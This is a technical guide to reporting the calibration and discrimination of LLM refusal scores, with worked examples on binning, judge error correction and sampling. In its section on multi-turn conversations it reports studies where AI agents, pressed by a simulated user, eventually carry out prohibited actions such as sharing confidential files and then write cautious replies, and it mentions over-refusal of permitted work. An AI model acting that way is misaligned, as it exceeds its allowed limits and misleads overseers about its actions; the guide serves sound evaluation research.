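# How to report the calibration and discrimination of learned refusal decisions

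## What a refusal score predicts, and what calibration and discrimination mean

Developers train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, to decline some requests, such as those for instructions on building a weapon or questions that rest on a false premise. A learned refusal decision is a refusal that results from this training rather than from a hand-written list of forbidden words. A refusal score is a number that rises with the chance that the model will decline. It is usually available, or can be computed, before the decision. Predicted risk is the same score read as a probability.

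Two properties determine how far anyone can rely on a refusal score. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If the score is well calibrated, the model refuses about 30% of requests with a predicted refusal probability of 0.3. Discrimination is how well the score separates the requests that the model refuses from the ones it answers. A score can have either property without the other. Much of the difficulty in reporting on refusal scores comes from confusing the two, or from testing a score against an outcome other than the one it predicts.

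### Where refusal scores come from

The simplest source of a refusal score is a separate classifier trained on past requests and their outcomes. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, built an early one for ChatGPT. They sent ChatGPT 1,706 prompts and labelled each reply by hand as compliance or refusal. They trained a classifier on those labels that takes the reply as input, and their best version, based on Google's text model BERT, was right 96.5% of the time. They then used it to label the replies to 10,000 further questions from the website Quora, and trained a second classifier on these labels to predict refusal from the prompt alone. The second classifier was right 75.9% of the time on 985 questions whose replies they had labelled by hand.

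Recognising a refusal is clearly easier than forecasting one, although the gap between the two figures is only a rough guide because they come from different test sets. For comparison with the 75.9%, a rule that always forecast "answered" would have been right about 69% of the time, since ChatGPT answered 93% of the roughly 400 questions that Quora classed as sincere and 53% of the roughly 600 it classed as insincere. Reuter and Schulze suspected that the randomness in ChatGPT's replies limits how accurate any yes-or-no forecast can be. They suggested sending each prompt several times and predicting the likelihood of refusal instead. Calibration applies only when the forecast is a probability of this kind.

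Other scores come from inside the model that does the refusing. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on replies that each began with an added token (tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes). The token was "refuse" for refusals and "respond" for ordinary answers. The trained model begins each reply with one of these tokens. The score is the probability of the refuse token, computed by the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw outputs into probabilities summing to 1. The system emits the refuse token when the score exceeds a threshold that the operator sets. In one example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". The model points out that H. G. Wells wrote it when the threshold is low, but supplies a date, 1952, when the threshold is high. Jain and colleagues concede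 that the probability "may not be perfectly calibrated", so they measure the refusal rate at many thresholds.

A refusal score can also be computed for a model without such a token. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, add up the probability that a model gives to a fixed list of refusal replies. While they fine-tuned a small Qwen model for safety, this sum reached about 10% for a harmless request to describe how a hurricane forms. The sum can therefore show a drift towards refusal before the model actually refuses. It probably underestimates the chance of refusal, though, because no list covers every way of declining.

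Guard models are separate classifiers that mark requests or replies as safe or unsafe. Many of them are themselves language models whose verdict is a word, and Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, turn the verdict into a number by renormalising. If u and s are the raw outputs for "unsafe" and "safe", then

predicted harm = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

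The formula ignores the probability of every word other than "unsafe" and "safe". If the model gave "unsafe" a probability of 0.02, "safe" 0.01 and all other words the remaining 0.97, the formula would still return 0.67. The score lies between 0 and 1, but that alone does not make it a trustworthy probability. Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their study because one cannot simply read those services' scores as probabilities. The score also predicts harm under the policy the guard model learned, and it bears on refusal only where someone uses it to decide when to refuse.

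The most direct way to get a refusal score is to send the model the same request twenty times and calculate the share of refusals. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, across four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is) and five random seeds. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, got different labels in different runs. For those prompts, a share describes the model's behaviour better than a single label does. This method takes twenty calls per request, and the score moves in steps of 0.05. The share also depends on the settings used. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the label from many runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

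Finally, one can ask the model to forecast its own refusals. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to forecast whether they would refuse each of 300 requests and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. He then sent each request in a fresh context, without the forecast, and recorded what the model did. He repeated the procedure with two paraphrases of every request.

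### The two properties, defined

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), reprints a table of rain forecasts from 1920. Fifteen of the forecasts put the chance of rain between 40% and 49%, and it rained after eight of them, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little low. Only a group of forecasts can be calibrated or miscalibrated. If a model refuses a request with a predicted refusal risk of 0.1, the prediction may still be good, because we expect the model to refuse one in ten such requests.

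Write S for the score and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 when the model refuses and Y = 0 when it answers. The score is calibrated if, for every value s that it takes,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

For discrimination, pick one refused request and one answered request at random. The measure is the probability that the refused one has the higher score, with a tie counting half:

P(S_refused > S_answered) + ½ P(S_refused = S_answered)

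The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) can be computed by pairing every refused request with every answered one and finding the share of pairs in which the refused request has the higher score, with ties counted as half. A score that carries no information gets 0.5, and one that puts every refused request above every answered one gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving or squaring every score leaves discrimination unchanged but may make calibration much worse.

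Calibration and discrimination are independent, as two extreme cases show. Suppose a model refuses 5% of requests, and a classifier gives every request a refusal probability of 0.05. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate the requests the model will refuse from those it will answer. If it instead assigns 0.02 to each request the model will refuse and 0.01 to each it will answer, discrimination is perfect, but the probabilities are far too low for the refused requests. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) studies point scores of the kind doctors use to estimate the risk of a stroke. It reports the area under the curve alongside calibration because, when one outcome is rare, a score that is the same for everyone can have a low calibration error.

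Gondil's results show a milder form of the same split between discrimination and calibration. He measured discrimination with d′, a statistic from signal detection theory. It takes the share of actual refusals that a model forecast and the share of answered requests that it wrongly forecast as refusals, converts both to standard deviations on a normal curve, and subtracts the second from the first. Llama 3.1 405B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same d′, at 3.29 and 3.25. Yet Sonnet's forecasts were right 95.7% of the time and Llama's 80.0%, because Llama forecast refusal far too often. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of correct forecasts, was 0.017 for Sonnet and 0.216 for Llama.

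That error concerns the model's confidence that its forecast, whether "refuse" or "answer", is correct. Liu and colleagues define calibration for guard models in the same way. This requirement is weaker than the formula above, even with only two outcomes, because errors at opposite ends of the scale can cancel. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 requests with a predicted refusal risk of 0.9, and none of 100 requests with a predicted risk of 0.1. It forecasts "refuse" for the first group and "answer" for the second, both with 90% confidence, and 180 of the 200 forecasts are right, so confidence matches accuracy exactly. Yet the predicted probability of refusal is ten points too high in both groups. A report on refusal should use the probability of refusal and say so, since a small error in confidence does not guarantee a small error in that probability.

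### Three plots and their targets

Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against predicted probability. The points for a calibrated score lie on the diagonal. For refusals, people draw three different plots that look alike, but the points should lie on the diagonal in only two of them.

| Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | What the plot tests | Ideal curve |
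|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted refusal | Share of requests that the model refused | Whether the score forecasts behaviour | Diagonal |
| Predicted harm | Share of requests with a "harmful" label | Whether the score forecasts the harm label | Diagonal |
| Predicted harm | Share of requests that the model refused | Where the policy draws its line | Step |

When a plot has predicted refusal probability on the horizontal axis and the observed refusal rate on the vertical, a calibrated score lies on the diagonal by definition. The plot tests calibration only if something other than a cut-off on the same score makes the decision. If an operator refuses every request that scores above 0.6, the observed refusal rate is 0 below 0.6 and 1 above it, however good or bad the score is, so the plot shows only the operator's setting. The refusal token of Jain and colleagues works this way once they fix a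 threshold. The diagonal is a real test for a classifier that reads prompts and predicts what a separate chat model will do, because the classifier's score does not decide whether the model refuses.

Predicted harm can be plotted against harm labels in the same way, but Y = 1 now means that an annotator or a benchmark has marked the request as harmful, whether or not a chat model refuses it. Liu and colleagues drew such plots, on the confidence scale, for guard models on a public test set. Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence, but were correct less often than that confidence implied.

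Teams often plot predicted harm against refusals because they have only harm scores from a guard model and refusals from their logs. This mixed plot can mislead because a model's refusals don't always match its internal representation of harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) traces harmfulness and refusal to hidden states at different positions in the prompt, and the correlation between them is not always strong. When one of its experiments removed the fixed tokens that a chat template adds after the user's text, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on a set of harmful instructions fell from 96.0% to 58.9%, though the instructions were just as harmful. Models also refuse for reasons that no harm score could predict. The test set that Jain and colleagues used sorts requests that a model should decline into five categories, which include safety as well as incomplete and unanswerable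 questions.

### Why the ideal policy is a step

Even if harm were the only reason to refuse, the mixed plot should not follow the diagonal. Let h be the probability that a request is harmful. Let R be the cost of a wrong refusal, which turns away a harmless request, and A the cost of a wrong answer, which helps with a harmful one. Right decisions cost nothing. Then refusing has an expected cost of (1 − h) × R, since the refusal is wrong whenever the request is harmless, and answering has an expected cost of h × A. Refusing is the cheaper choice when

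(1 − h) × R < h × A

Adding h × R to both sides gives R < h × (R + A), and so the rule is to refuse when

h > R / (R + A)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this standard result of cost-sensitive classification to Elkan. The threshold is 1/10 if a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, and 4/5 if a wrong refusal is four times as bad as a wrong answer. In practice nobody knows h, only a score that estimates it. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that if the score is calibrated, someone who sees only the score does best to treat it as the true probability and use the same threshold.

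So the ideal curve is zero up to the threshold and one above it. With a threshold of 0.1, a model is right to refuse every request with a 30% chance of harm, even though this puts it 70 points above the plot's diagonal. Following the diagonal would be worse. Suppose there are 100 requests with h = 0.3, and each wrong refusal adds 1 to the loss while each wrong answer adds 9. Refusing all of them gives a loss of 70. Refusing a random 30 and answering the other 70 gives an expected loss of 21 from wrong refusals and 189 from wrong answers, for a total of 210.

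Real models seem to behave roughly this way. Gondil's requests came in five levels of harm, and the refusal rate was 0.3% at level 3 ("borderline") and 57% at level 4 ("likely harmful"). He also found almost no requests that a model refused between 40% and 60% of the time, at most one per model, and took this as a sign of sharp transitions. This second finding is weaker than it looks because most requests had only three versions, the original and two paraphrases, so the refusal share could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Larsen's twenty runs per prompt are better evidence. Between 72% and 82% of prompts kept the same label in every run, although all of them were harmful, and a set with more borderline prompts might well be less consistent. Gondil's levels are also ranks, not probabilities, so the jump shows that the curve is steep but not whether it falls at the right threshold for a given pair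 of costs.

A good policy can also produce a gentle slope in the mixed plot. The consequences of a wrong decision may differ between requests, and then each request has its own threshold. If half of all requests concern weapons, with a threshold of 0.1, and half concern copyright, with a threshold of 0.5, a perfect policy would refuse nothing below 0.1, half of everything between 0.1 and 0.5, and everything above 0.5. With a dozen topics pooled, the steps start to look like a steady slope. Drawing one plot per topic would distinguish a mixture of sensible thresholds from an erratic policy. Errors in the harm score also make the slope gentler, because they put some requests on the wrong side of the threshold.

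Calibration along the whole scale hardly matters when the threshold is fixed. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes this point for medical classifiers, whose scores need to be calibrated only at the threshold and elsewhere need only fall on the correct side of it. Calibration across the scale is useful when the threshold has to move, because the relative seriousness of the two kinds of error has changed or because harmful requests have become rarer or more common. Silva Filho and colleagues give the adjustment for a change in the share of harmful requests. If a guard model is calibrated on data where half the requests are harmful and deployed where one in a hundred is, the adjustment moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, assuming both kinds of error are equally serious. Without calibrated scores, the operator would have to search for a new threshold on fresh data after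 every such change.

### "Calibrated refusal" in the loose sense

Much of the literature on refusals uses "calibration" for something else. In the title of the paper by Jain and colleagues, calibrating refusals means raising or lowering the refusal rate. In *RISA* (2026), "refusal calibration" means correcting both refusals of benign prompts and answers to harmful ones. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) has "guard calibration" in its subtitle and reports refusal rates on benign and harmful prompts at selected settings. These uses fit the ordinary sense of "well calibrated" as "well adjusted", but a refusal rate at one setting cannot show whether the predicted event occurs for 30% of prompts scored 0.3.

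*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) includes both senses of calibration. It tests whether a model declines to answer when its source documents are ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. Its main metric, the Calibrated Refusal Score, is the unweighted average of a model's accuracy on questions it should answer and its accuracy on questions it should refuse. Claude 4 Sonnet got 57.7% and 73.0%, for a score of about 65%. This calculation uses no predicted probabilities. *RefusalBench* measures calibration in the statistical sense separately, by asking models how sure they are. When Claude 4 Sonnet chose the top confidence band, which the paper counts as 95%, it was right 68.5% of the time. Readers can tell which sense of "calibrated refusal" is meant by checking whether the formula includes a predicted probability.

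### The 1,000-prompt example

Suppose a team has a classifier that reads a prompt and predicts the probability that a chat model will refuse it. The team sends 1,000 test prompts to the chat model and records which ones it refuses. The numbers are invented, and the classifier gives only five different values to keep the arithmetic short.

| Predicted refusal | Prompts | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 20 |
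| 0.3 | 200 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 210 |

The base rate of refusal is 0.21. The diagonal is the right target for these data because the outcome is refusal, whether or not the prompt was harmful, and the classifier does not affect the chat model's decision.

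## Deciding what counts as a refusal and collecting the outcomes

The team in the 1,000-prompt example counted 210 refusals. To get that number, it had to decide whether a partial answer counts as a refusal, who or what would read the replies, and how many times to send each prompt. Different decisions would have produced a different count and therefore a different assessment of the same scores.

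### Full and partial refusals

*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) defines refusal broadly, as a model declining an instruction or failing to carry it out fully. This includes requests the model cannot fulfill, such as asking a text-only model to draw a picture, and requests it should not fulfill. A team that cares only about safety may want to drop the "cannot" refusals, but then somebody has to label the reason for each refusal, and people often disagree about reasons. When four annotators sorted 501 refusals into categories, all four agreed on a single category for only 27% of them. Von Recum and colleagues had picked unusual cases on purpose, so ordinary refusals are probably easier to sort.

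How partial answers are classified can change the numbers a great deal. Larsen had his judges use three labels: refuse, partial (limited information with caveats) and comply. By one judge's labels, Llama 3.1 8B refused 83.1% of the time, answered partially 10.9% of the time and complied 5.9% of the time. Counting partial answers as refusals raises the refusal rate to 94.0%.

The effect on some prompts is far larger. One request for copyrighted content got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers in twenty runs, so its refusal rate is 10%, or 65% if partial answers count as refusals. For a group of such prompts, a predicted risk of 0.6 would be far too high under the first definition but about right under the second. The definition also affects comparisons between models. Qwen 3 8B refused 14 percentage points more often than Gemma 3 12B, but only 6 points more often when partial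 answers were included. Gondil's ranking of models by how well they forecast their own refusals also changed with the definition.

The safest approach is to store all three labels, fix the rule for partial answers before looking at any scores, and then repeat the analysis with the opposite rule.

### Model refusals and provider blocks

Companies that sell access to a model often put a filter in front of it, and a user may not be able to tell whether the filter or the model refused a request. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, separated the two kinds of refusal for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task in steps. Their test includes 61 routine biology tasks adapted from published research. With GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40% of attempts at these tasks, and the model itself declined 4%.

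The 4% is a share of all attempts. Only about 60% of them reached the model, and it refused roughly 7% of those. We can't infer from either figure what GPT-5.5 would have done with the blocked tasks. The filters seem to react to alarming words such as "pathogen", and the model might well have refused a larger share of the tasks that contain them.

Whether a block counts as a refusal depends on what the score predicts. If a classifier predicts what the user will experience, blocks and the model's own refusals should both count. A score from inside the model, like the refuse token of Jain and colleagues, can predict only the model's own decision, so a blocked request has no outcome for that score and belongs in a separate column. Blocks can usually be identified from the raw record. Wintermute and colleagues recognised them by a special stop code from Anthropic and by fixed sentences from OpenAI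 and xAI.

Failed runs also need their own column. Of the study's 5,136 runs, 509 produced nothing usable, and Wintermute and colleagues kept these in the denominator as "not blocked". When a tenth of runs fail, a refusal rate of 30% across all runs is equivalent to 33% across the runs that worked.

### The first turn and the whole conversation

A user who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, claim to have permission or keep asking. In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as agents in simulated workplaces, in conversations averaging 14.7 turns. A second language model played the user and adapted each message to the agent's last reply. Among conversations in which the agent initially refused a prohibited action, they counted how many ended with the agent carrying it out.

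| Model | Conversations with an initial refusal | Share of those that later ended in the prohibited action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 20% | 60% |

For GPT-4o, a label based on the first refusal would give a refusal rate of 57%, but at most 42% of the conversations still counted as refusals at the end. The exact percentages may be unreliable, since Asif and colleagues call their findings preliminary and two of their tables conflict. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol goes from refusal to the prohibited action in 4% of adversarial conversations, but in the other it takes the prohibited action in only 2% of them, whether or not it refused first. The tables conflict in the same way for three other models. These discrepancies are too small to explain the broad pattern, in which weaker models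 give way far more often.

A score computed from the opening prompt predicts the first reply and cannot account for what the user writes in later turns. A team that wants to predict how conversations end should either recompute the score at every turn or state that it is testing an opening score against a final outcome.

Labelling a conversation from its last reply alone is unreliable, because an agent can share a confidential file and then write a cautious message about confidentiality. In *BLINDSPOT*, labels based on the final response alone matched the full labels in 71% of cases and missed 22% of the conversations in which the agent had done something prohibited. The full labels therefore draw on records of what the agent did, and have five values: safe completion, unsafe completion, correct refusal, over-refusal and indeterminate. For a score that predicts refusal, correct refusals and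 over-refusals are both Y = 1. Indeterminate conversations, such as those where a tool broke down, are neither 1 nor 0.

### Turning annotators' votes into labels

Von Recum and colleagues set out a rule for combining the votes of several annotators, which counts a reply as a refusal if the share who call it one reaches a threshold. A 2–2 split counts as a refusal at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75. Split votes are probably common among partial answers, so the rule for ties and the rule for partial answers affect many of the same prompts.

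The share of votes can also serve as an outcome. It represents the probability that an annotator would call the reply a refusal, which differs from the probability that the model refuses. Suppose one prompt always gets the same evasive reply, which half of annotators consider a refusal, and another gets a flat refusal half the time and a full answer otherwise. Both have a value of 0.5, but a more precise estimate requires more annotators for the first prompt and more sampled replies for the second.

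A classifier learns to predict the outcome it is trained on. Von Recum and colleagues want theirs to predict the probability that annotators see a refusal, but their training formula uses the binary label produced by thresholding. If three out of four annotators would call a certain kind of reply a refusal, the majority label is 1 for nearly every such reply, and the classifier learns to predict a value near 1 instead of 0.75. It would then look overconfident when tested against individual votes.

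### How refusal judges differ

Few teams can pay people to read thousands of replies, so most use an automatic refusal judge. Sensitivity and specificity measure the judge's quality. Sensitivity is the share of actual refusals it labels as refusals, and specificity is the share of actual answers it labels as answers.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, measured both for two judges: a phrase rule, which looks for wording such as "I'm sorry", and a Llama guard model. They labelled the replies to 50 harmful instructions by hand and compared those labels with each judge's.

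| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase rule | 36% | 100% | 68% |
| Guard model | 84% | 88% | 86% |

The overall figures imply that 25 of the 50 replies were refusals, so the phrase rule detected 9 of them and the guard model 21. With so few refusals, the guard model's true sensitivity could be from about 65% to 94%. Its specificity may also be worse on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Guard models detect unsafe text, so using one to identify refusals could count a helpful bread recipe as a refusal because it is safe. All 50 instructions were harmful, so the test could not reveal this kind of mistake.

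The phrase rule did badly because models decline in many ways. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) fitted a simple model to predict the log probability that Llama 3.2 3B would begin its reply with "I can't". On one set of harmful prompts, the cut-off that best separated refusals from answers was −27.95, a probability of less than one in a trillion, even though a language model that judged the full replies classified about 63% of them as refusals.

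Even capable language models disagree with each other as judges. Larsen gave Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku the same instructions and had them label the same replies from two models. They agreed on 89.1% of the labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62. Switching the judge changed the measured refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 83.1% to 79.3%.

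### What judge errors do to the observed rates

Let r be the true refusal rate in a group of requests, s the judge's sensitivity and t its specificity. The judge labels a reply as a refusal in two situations. Either the reply is a refusal and the judge recognises it, which happens in a share r·s of all cases, or the reply is an answer and the judge gets it wrong, which happens in a share (1 − r)(1 − t). The apparent refusal rate is the sum:

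apparent rate = r·s + (1 − r)(1 − t)

Collecting the terms in r gives

apparent rate = (1 − t) + (s + t − 1)·r

This is a straight line. Suppose the refusals in the 1,000-prompt example are the true ones, and the team had used one of the two judges from Yang and colleagues instead.

| Predicted refusal | True refusal rate | Apparent rate, guard model | Apparent rate, phrase rule |
|---|---|---|---|
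| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| All | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The risk bins are in the same order in every column. As long as s + t is greater than 1 and the judge makes the same errors in every bin, a bin with a higher true refusal rate also has a higher apparent rate. However, the judge's errors distort calibration. The classifier's lowest score, 0.1, is too high for a true rate of 0.04, but the guard model's labels make it look too low. In the top bin, the phrase rule makes the classifier seem to overpredict refusal about threefold, when the true gap is ten percentage points.

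Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the apparent rate is too high when r is below (1 − t)/(2 − s − t) and too low when r is above it. For the guard model, this threshold is 0.12/0.28, or about 0.43. Because most requests to a chatbot are harmless and get an answer, specificity is the main concern in the lower bins.

Solving the equation for r gives a correction that Lee and colleagues trace to Rogan and Gladen (1978):

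r = (apparent rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

For the lowest bin, the corrected rate is (0.149 − 0.12)/0.72 = 0.04, which is correct. In practice the team has only estimates of s and t. With the variance formula from Lee and colleagues and 25 hand-labelled replies of each kind, a 95% interval for the corrected rate in the lowest bin runs from 0 to about 22%, which is too wide to be much use. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. Labelling 250 true answers instead of 25 would shrink the interval to between 0 and 11%, while labelling more true refusals would barely change it. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest a small pilot, with about ten replies of each kind, to find out where further labels would help most.

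The correction becomes unstable when s + t − 1 is small, because it divides by that number. The corrected rate can also fall below zero, which happens when the apparent rate is lower than the judge's false alarms alone would produce. In that case, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction in a study of scientific peer review, sets the result to zero.

A sensitivity measured for one purpose may not be valid for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a judge's error rates for a new model assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models' replies. *Catching One in Five* (2026) adds that the sensitivity must refer to the same unit as the rate. A per-conversation sensitivity would be wrong in the formula for a per-turn rate.

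The most serious problem for a calibration test is a judge whose errors depend on the score. Suppose the two highest bins have true refusal rates of 0.50 and 0.80, and the judge never labels an answer as a refusal. If it detects 90% of the refusals in the 0.7 bin but only 50% of those in the 0.9 bin, perhaps because the model declines the most sensitive requests with long, sympathetic redirections, the apparent rates are 0.45 and 0.40. The order of the two bins is now reversed, and applying the same correction to every bin cannot restore it. The remedy is to hand-label some replies from every bin and compare the judge's error rates across bins.

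### One sample or several

Larsen found that labels change between runs even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely word. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label across five runs at that setting, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. The judge alone caused some of these changes, including at least 9 of the 81 for Qwen 2.5 7B at temperature 0.

It makes sense to give each prompt a refusal probability q for one model at one set of settings. If you send the prompt m times, the observed refusal rate can take only m + 1 values, and with five samples a prompt with q = 0.1 will show no refusals 59% of the time. A single sample can only be 0 or 1, so it gives little information about any one prompt. But calibration is measured over bins of prompts, and the average of these zeros and ones is still an unbiased estimate of a bin's refusal rate.

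For that purpose many prompts sampled once are better than fewer prompts sampled often. Let B be the variance of q across the prompts in a bin and W the average of q(1 − q), which is the variance from the model's own randomness. If a team draws n prompts at random and samples each one m times, the variance of the observed refusal rate is

(B + W/m) / n

If the team can make N calls in total and samples each prompt m times, it can use n = N/m prompts. The variance is then (m·B + W)/N, which is smallest when m = 1. Suppose half the prompts in a bin have q = 0.1 and half have q = 0.9, so that B = 0.16 and W = 0.09. Sampling 1,000 prompts once each gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Sampling 50 prompts 20 times each takes the same number of calls but gives a standard error of 5.7 points, about the same as sampling 76 prompts once each.

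This changes when prompts are scarce. Fourteen specialists wrote the tasks for *BioSecBench-Refusal*, and running each task three times took much less work than writing three times as many tasks. Extra samples per prompt reduce the W part of the variance but not the B part, and any confidence interval has to treat the samples from one prompt as a cluster.

Repeated samples also show whether refusals vary between prompts or between samples of the same prompt, which single samples cannot show. Suppose two bins each have a refusal rate of 50%. In the first, the model is equally likely to refuse or answer every prompt. In the second, it always refuses half the prompts and never refuses the rest. A score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for both bins, but a better score could separate refusals from answers only in the second. Two samples per prompt are enough to distinguish the bins, because the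 two outcomes will differ half the time in the first and never in the second. A sensible compromise is to sample most prompts once and a random subset at least twice.

The team should keep each prompt's share of refusals, however many samples it takes, rather than replace it with the most common label. If a model refuses each prompt in a group 60% of the time, with enough samples the most common label will be "refusal" for nearly all of them, and a correct score of 0.6 will look 40 points too low. Larsen recommends one sample at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and ten when pooling across temperatures, but that advice is for finding the most common label, not for estimating q. Counting a prompt if any of its runs produces a given outcome is even worse, because the measured rate rises with the number of runs. *BLINDSPOT* includes such a measure for unsafe actions, and GPT-4o's rate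 rises from 23% with one run to 51% with ten.

### Drawing and splitting the test prompts

A score needs separate prompts for training, for recalibration (adjusting the scores afterwards to match observed frequencies) and for testing. In the 1,000-prompt example, the team could replace the score 0.1 with 0.04, 0.3 with 0.15 and so on down the table, and the new scores would be perfectly calibrated on those prompts by construction. The team would need new prompts to check whether the adjustment works. Cut-offs also need to be chosen and tested on separate prompts. Habibi and colleagues chose theirs on training data, then measured accuracy on the 20% of prompts they had held back. The hand-labelled replies used to measure the judge's errors should also be separate from the test data, because the margins of error in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) assume that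 the two are independent.

If the data contain several versions of one request, all of them belong in the same split. Von Recum and colleagues expanded 104,000 synthetic examples into about 7.2 million, or 69 versions of each original, by adding slang, spelling errors, changes of tone and the like. A random split would put versions of almost every original in both the training and test sets, so a classifier could score well on the test by remembering requests. Larsen removed near-duplicates by comparing spelling, which catches copied prompts but misses paraphrases.

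Asif and colleagues apply the same rule to what they call safe twins. A safe twin keeps the task and changes only the fact that made it prohibited. In one pair, the agent's prohibited task is to send a confidential report to an outside recipient, and the safe twin is to send it to an authorised colleague. Twins are useful for testing a refusal score because a classifier that reacts only to the word "confidential" will give both tasks the same score.

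The last choice is how many risky prompts to include. Refusals are rare in ordinary traffic, so a random sample may leave the upper bins almost empty, and teams tend to oversample prompts with high scores. If selection depends on the score alone, this doesn't bias the refusal rate within each bin, but it changes every figure that averages over all prompts. Suppose 90% of real requests score 0.1, but only half of the team's 1,000 prompts do. Each prompt that scores 0.1 should then have a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each of the others a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the model refused 20 prompts in the first group and 190 in the second, the weighted number of refusals is 20 × 1.8 + 190 × 0.2 = 74. The base rate in real traffic is therefore 7.4%, compared with 21% in the unweighted sample. Without a record of the weights, nobody can make this conversion later. Oversampling by topic requires weights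 even within a bin, because the model may refuse one topic more often than another at the same score.

Selecting prompts by their outcome does more damage. Habibi and colleagues balanced their harmful prompts by discarding about 40% of those the model had refused, which lowered the share of refusals from 63% to 50%. This served their purpose of removing the advantage of always guessing "refusal", but it would distort every bin in a calibration test. Suppose the model refuses exactly 80 of 100 prompts with a predicted risk of 0.8. Discarding 40% of the refusals leaves 48 refusals and 20 answers, so the observed rate falls to 71% and a perfectly calibrated score appears to be nine points too high. Weighting each remaining refusal by 1/0.6 corrects the distortion, but this requires a record of the fraction of refusals kept.

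## Drawing and reading a reliability diagram

Once each test prompt has a score and an outcome, a reliability diagram shows where on the scale predictions and refusals agree. The hard part of drawing one is grouping the prompts, because a poor grouping can hide real errors or make a good score look faulty.

### From scores to points

To draw a reliability diagram, researchers sort the prompts by predicted probability of refusal and divide them into bins. They then plot each bin's observed refusal rate against its mean prediction, with the diagonal drawn for comparison. A bar chart underneath should show the number of prompts in each bin, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a point is based on 8 prompts or 800.

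Each point's horizontal position should be the mean prediction in its bin, not the middle of the bin. Suppose a bin runs from 0 to 0.1, but nearly all its prompts score 0.01 and the model refuses 1% of them. A point at 0.05 would suggest that the score overpredicts refusal, even though the predictions match the refusal rate.

Each point also needs an interval, since a refusal rate from a limited number of prompts is only an estimate. The Wilson interval works well even in small bins. For k refusals among n prompts, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the two ends of the 95% interval are

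(p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

The more familiar interval, p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), has zero width when a bin contains no refusals, which would imply certainty that the model never refuses such prompts. For 0 refusals among 20 prompts, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.16.

The 1,000-prompt example gives these points:

| Mean prediction | Prompts | Observed refusal rate | 95% Wilson interval | Gap |
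|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 0.15 | 0.11 to 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.10 |

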